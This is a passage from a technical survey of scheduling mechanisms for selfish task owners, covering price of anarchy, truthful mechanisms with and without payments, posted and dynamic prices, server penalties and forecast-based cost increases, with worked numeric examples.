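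Owners may even accept a later finish to improve their rank. Suppose two tasks of size 1 share one machine, and a task of size 3 runs alone on the other and finishes last, at time 3. If the large task moves to the first machine and runs between the two small ones, it finishes at time 4. The second small task then finishes at time 5, so the owner of the large task moves up from third place to second.

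Deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete even if every task has size 1 or 2. For two identical machines, the designer can guarantee a stable assignment by having them run tasks in opposite orders. If the first machine runs Ann's task first and the second runs Bob's first, each owner stays on the machine that runs their task first, because moving would worsen their rank from 1.5 to 2. Lavie and Tamir find that competition for rank can make the outcome more or less efficient.

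### Running times that change with delay

The rules above assume that a task takes the same amount of time whenever it starts. But a cyberattack may take longer to contain the later the response begins, while other work gets faster as people learn. *Coordination Mechanisms with Time-Dependent Processing Times* (Borenstein and Tamir, 2026) models a task that starts at time t as taking b + a · t if delay lengthens it. If delay shortens it, the task takes b − a · t, but never less than some minimum.

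Growing tasks can make a bad order extremely costly. Suppose a = 1 and a machine has one task with b = 1 and ten tasks with b = 0, which take no time if they start at once. If the first task runs before the others, each of the ten doubles the time at which the machine finishes, and the last is done at time 1,024. If it runs last, everything is done at time 1. For n tasks with the same growth rate a on m identical machines, the price of anarchy for the last finishing time can grow like (1 + a)^(n/m) when all machines use the same arbitrary order. Running tasks in increasing order of b reduces it to

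**(2m + am − 1)/(m + a),**

which no longer depends on the number of tasks. With a = 0, this is the usual 2 − 1/m for shortest-first. Shortest-first was the poorer choice for balancing fixed tasks, but here it prevents delays from building on each other.

When a task gets shorter the later it starts, its owner may prefer a machine with other work ahead of it. Suppose a task takes 10 units of time if it starts at time 0, and 2 less for every unit of delay, down to a minimum of 1. Starting it at time 4.5 means it finishes at time 5.5 instead of 10. Borenstein and Tamir show that with such tasks, a stable assignment may not exist even on identical machines, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

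If no task shrinks faster than time passes, starting a task earlier never makes it finish later, and identical machines always have a stable assignment. The price of anarchy is then 3 − 1/m if each machine has its own arbitrary order and 3 − 2/m if all machines use the same order. Running the slowest-shrinking tasks first lowers it to 2. Running tasks in decreasing order of b/a lowers it to 2 − 1/m or e/(e − 1), about 1.58, whichever is larger.

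## Prices and truthful reports of task size

A planner who schedules the longest tasks first needs to know every task's size, but often only the task's owner knows it. Suppose two identical machines must run tasks of sizes 3, 3 and 1. If all owners are honest, the two 3s start immediately on different machines, and the small task starts at time 3 and finishes at time 4. If the small task's owner claims its size is 3.1, it starts first. The planner then puts both 3s on the other machine, so the loads are 6 and 1 instead of 4 and 3.

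How much an owner gains by lying depends on when the machine returns the task. *Truthful algorithms for scheduling selfish tasks on parallel machines* (Angel, Bampis and Pascual, 2006) distinguishes two models. If the machine returns a task as soon as it is done, the owner in the example gets it back at time 1. If the machine holds the task until its declared time is up, the owner gets it back at time 3.1. Holding the task reduces the gain from lying, but the owner in the example still gets it back earlier than by reporting honestly, when it would finish at time 4.

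A mechanism is *truthful* if no owner gains by misreporting. For mechanisms without payments, Angel and colleagues assume that owners can overstate the size of a task but not understate it. A designer could enforce this limit by stopping each task when its declared time runs out.

### Truthfulness without payments

Shortest-first is truthful because overstating a size can only move a task back in the order. The tasks ahead of it stay ahead, and others may join them, so it cannot start earlier. However, shortest-first has a weaker guarantee: the largest load on m identical machines is at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum.

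Angel and colleagues note that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better ratio. If machines return tasks when they are done, a short argument for two machines shows why:

1. Suppose there are three tasks of size 1. At least one of them cannot start before time 1.
2. If its owner claims a size of 2, a truthful planner must not start the task any earlier, or the lie would pay.
3. The planner cannot tell this lie from an honest report of sizes 2, 1 and 1. The task of size 2 must therefore start at time 1 or later in that case too, and it finishes at time 3 or later. The optimum is 2, so the ratio is at least 3/2.

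With m machines and m(m − 1) + 1 tasks of size 1, the same steps give 2 − 1/m. The argument fails if machines hold tasks until their declared time. The planner could then start the task at time 0, because the liar would get it back at time 2, no earlier than before.

A planner who randomises can do better if owners care only about their expected finishing time. Angel and colleagues combine longest-first with a delayed version of shortest-first. This version assigns tasks to the machines in turn, in increasing order of size, and starts each task when 1/m of the previous one is done. The planner uses the delayed schedule with probability m/(m + 1) and longest-first with probability 1/(m + 1).

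To see why this is truthful, suppose an owner's lie moves their task past larger tasks with a total size of D. Under longest-first, the task starts at most D earlier, which lowers its expected start time by at most D/(m + 1). Under the delayed schedule, it starts exactly D/m later, which raises its expected start time by D/(m + 1). The lie therefore never makes the expected start time earlier. In the example with sizes 3, 3 and 1, the small task's expected finish time is 2 if its owner is honest and 3 if the owner claims a size of 3.1.

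The expected ratio of this mix is

**2 − (5/3 + 1/(3m))/(m + 1).**

*Randomized truthful algorithms for scheduling selfish tasks on parallel machines* shows that there are further randomised truthful algorithms, for identical and unrelated machines, if computing time does not matter. On identical machines, a coin toss is enough to achieve a ratio of 3/2:

1. The planner finds an assignment with the smallest possible largest load, OPT, and lists each machine's tasks from longest to shortest.
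2. If the coin lands heads, each machine runs its tasks in this order without gaps. Let s be the time when a given task starts.
3. If it lands tails, that task starts at OPT − s instead. This reverses the order on each machine. The time between two successive starts equals the size of the larger task, and the smaller one runs in that time, so the tasks do not overlap.
4. Every task has an expected starting time of OPT/2. Overstating a size cannot lower OPT, so it cannot bring this time forward.
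5. The last task finishes by OPT after heads and by 2 · OPT after tails, which averages at most 1.5 · OPT.

This mechanism also gives all owners the same expected wait, whatever the size of their task. With sizes 3, 3 and 1, OPT is 4 and each owner's expected wait is 2 units of time. If the small task's owner claims a size of 3.1, OPT rises to 6 and the expected wait rises to 3.

Even with randomising, a truthful planner cannot guarantee a ratio below 3/2 − 1/(2m) on m machines that return tasks as soon as they are done. Suppose 202 tasks of size 1 share two machines. Their average starting time is at least 50, so at least one owner expects to start at time 50 or later. If that owner claims a size of 201, a truthful planner still cannot start the task before time 50 on average. If the claim were true, the task would finish at time 251 or later on average, while the optimum would be 201. Larger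 instances of this kind establish the general bound.

| Identical machines | Shortest-first | Mix of Angel and colleagues | Coin toss | Lower limit for randomised mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.45 |

Both randomised mechanisms need a central planner, because each machine's schedule depends on the tasks on other machines. Angel and colleagues also study a coordination mechanism for two machines. One machine always runs its shortest task first. The other does so with probability p and otherwise runs its longest task first. The expected ratio is 4/3 + p/6, but the mechanism is not truthful for arbitrary sizes. Suppose the sizes are 1, 1, 1.9 and 2, and p is 2/3. The owner of the size 1.9 task expects to finish at time 3.23 by reporting honestly, but at 2.77 by claiming a size of 2.1, even if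 the machine holds the task for its full declared length.

The lie works because the two largest tasks are close in size. If machines hold tasks and each possible size is at least 1.5 times the next smaller one, the mechanism is truthful for p = 2/3, with a ratio of 1.44. A computing centre that sells slots of one, two, four or eight hours could use it, provided the tasks fill their slots.

### When can payments make a rule truthful?

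Suppose now that the designer can charge owners, and each owner wants to minimise their finishing time plus the charge. This assumes that a unit of time is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If some owners are in more of a hurry than others, the designer also has to learn how much each owner values time.

*Online Selfish Load Balancing* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2024) identifies the assignment rules that payments can make truthful when tasks arrive one by one at machines of different speeds. The condition, called *job-side monotonicity*, is that reporting a larger size must not lead to a slower machine on average, as measured by expected running time per unit of size.

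Let u(q) be this time per unit of task size after a report of q, and let F(q) be the waiting time plus the charge. An owner who reports q for a task of true size p has a cost of F(q) + p · u(q).

The condition is necessary. Take two sizes p < q. If the owner of p does not gain by reporting q, and the owner of q does not gain by reporting p, then

**F(p) + p · u(p) ≤ F(q) + p · u(q) and F(q) + q · u(q) ≤ F(p) + q · u(p).**

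Adding these inequalities gives (q − p)(u(q) − u(p)) ≤ 0, so u(q) cannot exceed u(p).

It is also sufficient, because the designer can choose the charge so that

**F(q) = F(0) + ∫₀^q u(t) dt − q · u(q).**

An owner who reports q instead of a smaller true size p then incurs an extra cost of ∫ₚ^q u(t) dt − (q − p) · u(q). This is never negative, because u never increases and so u(t) ≥ u(q) for every t between p and q. By the same reasoning, an owner can't gain by understating the size, which the mechanisms without payments had to assume owners wouldn't do.

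For example, suppose two machines with speeds 1 and 2 are empty, and the designer wants tasks of size up to 4 on the slow machine and larger ones on the fast machine. The formula gives a charge of 2 for the fast machine. For a task of size 4, time plus charge is then 4 on either machine. Owners of smaller tasks prefer the slow machine, and owners of larger ones prefer the fast machine. No charge could send the smaller tasks to the fast machine and the larger ones to the slow machine. The fast machine saves half a unit of time per unit of size, so if the owner of a task of size 3 is willing to pay for it, the owner of a task of size 5 is too.

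On identical machines, u is constant, so every assignment rule passes the test. The designer can make longest-first truthful by charging owners for the waiting they avoid. With sizes 3, 3 and 1, the owners of the 3s start at once and each pay 3, while the owner of the 1 waits for 3 units of time and pays nothing. Claiming a size of 3.1 would save that owner the wait but add a charge of 3. If charges are acceptable, the designer can therefore balance identical machines as well as if task sizes were public.

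### Posted prices

Owners don't have to report anything if the designer sets a price for each machine before the next task arrives. *Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* (Feldman, Fiat and Roytman, 2017) studies this approach for machines that run tasks in order of arrival. Each owner picks the machine with the lowest sum of finishing time and price. The prices don't depend on the size of the next task, so its owner has no reason to lie about it.

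Their opening example, with all times doubled, has a slow machine of speed 1, a fast one of speed 2, and tasks of sizes 2 and 4. If the smaller task arrives first and there are no prices, both owners choose the fast machine, which finishes at time 3. With a fixed price of 1.1 on the fast machine, the smaller task's owner chooses the slow one instead. Both machines then finish at time 2, which is optimal, whichever task arrives first.

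Fixed prices work here only because they suit the sizes of these two tasks. If both tasks were 100 times as large, a price of 1.1 would hardly matter, and both owners would choose the fast machine again. Feldman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, fixed prices improve on having no prices by at most a constant factor.

Their solution is to change the prices as loads change. They start from an existing algorithm called Slow-Fit, which puts each task on the slowest machine where it would finish by time 2Λ. Here Λ is an estimate of the best possible largest load. This keeps the fast machines free for large tasks that may arrive later. Let the slow machine have speed s₁ and load ℓ₁, and the fast one speed s₂ and load ℓ₂. If the slow machine is free of charge, the right price for the fast one is

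**ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ + (1 − s₁/s₂)(2Λ − ℓ₁).**

At this price, an owner prefers the slow machine exactly when their task would finish there by time 2Λ, with ties going to the slow machine. With Λ = 2, the example runs as follows:

| Next task | Loads before, slow and fast | Price of the fast machine | Cost on the slow machine | Cost on the fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
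| 4 | 2, 0 | 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The first owner chooses the slow machine and the second the fast one, so both loads are 2. If the larger task arrives first, its owner faces a cost of 4 on either machine and takes the slow one. The smaller task then goes to the fast machine, and the loads are 4 and 1. Without prices, this order would give the optimal loads of 2 and 2, so dynamic prices can make individual cases worse. However, they improve the worst case when there are many machines.

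The designer doesn't know Λ, so the full scheme first estimates it as the time that the first task takes on a fastest machine, and at least doubles the estimate when it proves too low. Prices cannot sort tasks by size between machines of equal speed, because the difference in cost between two such machines is the same for every task. The scheme therefore opens at most one machine of each speed at a time and puts an infinite price on the others.

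For any number of related machines, the largest load is then at most 4(3 + ε) times the optimum, where the designer can choose any ε > 0. This factor, slightly above 12 for small ε, is of little use for small systems, because putting every task on the fastest of m machines already keeps the largest load within m times the optimum. The table gives the order of growth for each type of machine when tasks arrive one by one.

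| Machines | No prices or fixed prices | Dynamic prices | Best algorithm that controls every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | constant | constant | constant |
| Related | log m | constant | constant |
| Restricted | log m | log m | log m |
| Unrelated | m | m | log m |

Prices do poorly on unrelated machines because they cannot depend on which machine suits the next task. A machine's total is its load plus its price. If two totals differ noticeably, an adversary can send a task that takes no time on the machine with the higher total and a tiny amount of time on the one with the lower total. The task's owner chooses the machine with the lower total, which wastes a little capacity. To keep this from happening endlessly, the designer has to keep all the totals nearly equal. The adversary then sends m tasks that take time 1 on the first machine and slightly more on the others. All their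 owners choose the first machine, which gets a load of m, although spreading the tasks out would have kept every load close to 1.

### Truthful tasks and truthful machines

Wang and colleagues consider a harder case, in which machine operators also have private information. Each operator reports a speed at the start, and each owner reports a size on arrival. A faster machine must never receive less work on average, or its operator might gain by reporting a lower speed.

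Their mechanism rounds every speed down to a power of 2 and ignores machines with a rounded speed below 1/m of the fastest. Like the pricing scheme, it keeps an estimate Λ of the optimum. For each task, it finds the slowest speed class that could run the task within time Λ. It then picks a machine at random from this class and all faster ones, with probabilities proportional to their rounded speeds.

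In their example, eight machines report speeds of 17, 7, 2 and five times 1. The rounded speeds are 16, 4, 2 and 1, and the five slowest machines drop out because 1 is less than 16/8. A first task of size 16 goes to the fastest machine and sets Λ to 1. The next task then has these chances:

| Reported size | Chance of the machine with rounded speed 16 | Speed 4 | Speed 2 | Expected time per unit of size |
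|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16/22 | 4/22 | 2/22 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 16/20 | 4/20 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

The last column, which uses the rounded speeds, falls when the reported size rises, as job-side monotonicity requires. To preserve this property, the mechanism places each task before deciding whether to double Λ. Otherwise, an owner could trigger a doubling with a slightly larger report, which would bring slower machines into the draw.

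The largest load is at most of order log m times the optimum, both on average and with probability at least 1 − 1/m². Requiring honesty from operators as well as owners weakens the guarantee from a constant factor to a logarithmic one. It is not known whether this loss is necessary, but independent random placement cannot achieve a factor below the order of log m / log log m, so a constant factor would require a different method.

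The mechanism also has a version for *load norms*. For q ≥ 1, raise each load to the power q, add up the results and take the q-th root. With q = 2, this is the square root of the sum of squared loads, and as q grows it approaches the largest load. The loss is at most of order

**m^((1/q)(1 − 1/q)) · (log m)^(1 + 1/q²).**

For q = 2, the first factor is the fourth root of m, whereas putting everything on the fastest machine can lose a factor of the square root of m. With 10,000 machines, these factors are 10 and 100. But the logarithmic factor is larger than 10 at that size, even without its unknown constant, so the improvement is mainly theoretical.

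### Penalties for users who share servers

So far, each owner has had one task that must stay on one machine. In *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, Kishor and Niyogi (2026) consider users who send streams of tasks and can divide them among servers. A server that can process μ tasks per unit of time and receives λ has an expected response time of 1/(μ − λ). Each user wants to minimize the average response time of their own tasks. Compared with the optimum, selfish users put more load on the fast servers and use no more servers overall.

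The total response time can be arbitrarily many times the optimum. Suppose one server can process 100 tasks per unit of time, thousands of others can process 1 each, and very many small users together send 99. If they all use the fast server, the response time there is 1. An empty slow server would be no faster, so nobody moves. If 9 of the 99 tasks went to slow servers instead, the response time of the other 90 would fall to 0.1. The total response time of the tasks arriving in one unit of time would then be about 18 instead of 99.

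Kishor and Niyogi propose a penalty for using overloaded servers, and users still choose their own servers. They prove conditions under which the penalty shifts load from fast servers to slower ones when all users send equal amounts. They also give sufficient conditions for the penalty to lower the overall cost.

In the example, a penalty worth 0.9 units of time per task would keep the fast server's load at 90. Its users would then wait 0.1 units and pay the equivalent of 0.9, so they would be no better off than before. Whoever collects the penalty receives the whole gain, so users benefit only if the designer returns it to them in some form. The refund must not depend on which server a user chooses, or it would cancel the incentive.

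### Raising costs with a demand forecast

The right penalty usually depends on how much work arrives. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who can use a forecast of demand that may be wrong. As in other coordination mechanisms, the designer can only add to costs and must do so before seeing the real demand. Here, the designer chooses the loads at which to add them.

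In a simple example, the designer expects four tasks of size 1. Each task on machine A has cost x, where x is the number of tasks on A, and each task on machine B has cost 3 + y, where y is the number on B. The optimum puts three tasks on A and one on B, for a total cost of 13, but putting all four on A is also stable and has a total cost of 16. The designer therefore raises the cost per task on A to 5 when A has four tasks, which leaves the optimal assignment as the only stable one.

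If five tasks arrive instead, the optimum puts three on A and two on B and costs 19. Without the change, the only stable assignment puts four on A and one on B and costs 20. With the change, both assignments are stable, but the one with four on A now costs 24. The wrong forecast has therefore improved the best stable assignment but made the worst one worse.

The general mechanism covers networks as well as single machines, with tasks that are either equal or infinitely small. Costs are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients. The designer chooses a number β between 1 and d + 1 to express confidence in the forecast. The total cost of the best stable assignment, including the increases, is then at most

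**(d + 1)/β times the original optimum if the forecast is right, and β(d + 1) times if it is wrong.**

| Confidence β, linear costs | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

For equal tasks and linear costs, the best stable assignment is within a factor of about 1.58 of the optimum without any intervention. The mechanism therefore improves on this guarantee only if β is above about 1.27, and the bound for a wrong forecast is then at least 2.54. Owners may also settle on a worse stable assignment, as in the five-task instance. For infinitely small tasks, the bound on the worst stable assignment is the larger of d + 1 and β^(d + 1), however wrong the forecast is.

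In general networks, if a designer requires every stable assignment to be optimal when the forecast is right, the designer cannot guarantee any limit on the loss when it is wrong. For infinitely small tasks on parallel machines open to everyone, however, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues report an earlier mechanism that meets this requirement and keeps the loss to at most d + 1 when the forecast is wrong.

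### Which measures these mechanisms protect

| Mechanism | Measure |
|---|---|
| Truthful mechanisms without payments (Angel and colleagues) | Time when the last task finishes |
| Dynamic posted prices (Feldman and colleagues) | Largest load |
| Truthful tasks and machines (Wang and colleagues) | Largest load and load norms |
| Penalties on servers (Kishor and Niyogi) | Total response time |
| Forecast-based cost increases | Total cost |

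Other work with selfish task owners uses different measures of time. Im, Moseley and colleagues use prices to limit the longest time between a task's arrival and its completion in *Minimizing Maximum Flow Time on Related Machines via Dynamic Posted Pricing*. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) give a mechanism for the weighted sum of finishing times when tasks arrive one by one in *Prompt Scheduling for Selfish Agents*. Angel, Bampis and colleagues prove in *Truthfulness for the sum of weighted completion times* that no truthful algorithm without payments can guarantee an approximation factor below 2 for the same sum, or below 3/2 if it may randomise.

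None of these results concerns the smallest load. For selfish machine operators, *A unified approach to truthful scheduling on related machines* (2012) cites a truthful mechanism that keeps the smallest load within a constant factor of the optimum, but there seems to be no published counterpart for selfish task owners.

Mechanisms that limit the largest load can leave machines idle. In the example of Wang and colleagues, five of the eight machines get no work. The prices of Feldman and colleagues leave the slow machine idle in the earlier example with speeds 1 and 3 and two tasks of size 3. The first task goes to the fast machine because the slow one has an infinite price at that point. The second owner also chooses the fast machine, where the cost is about 2.33, including a price of about 0.33, compared with 3 on the slow one.

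On identical machines, a designer can still protect the smallest load. With payments, longest-first is truthful, and its smallest load is always more than three quarters of the optimum. Without payments, the coin toss can be adapted. The planner assigns tasks by longest-first and replaces OPT in the starting times by

**T = W/m + (1 − 1/m) · p,**

where W is the total reported size and p the largest reported size. No load exceeds T, and overstating a size can only raise T, so owners have no reason to lie. The smallest load keeps its guarantee, but the delays mean that the last task may finish at up to about 2.2 times the optimum on average.

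A price can also remove the obstacle that arises when one machine is more than twice as fast as another. Suppose the speeds are again 1 and 3, and both owners can see the loads and move freely. With a fixed price of 1.5 on the fast machine, each owner's total cost (load plus price) is 3.5 if they share it, but 3 on the empty slow machine. One owner therefore moves, and the other stays at a cost of 2.5. This raises the smallest load from 0 to 1, which is the best possible.
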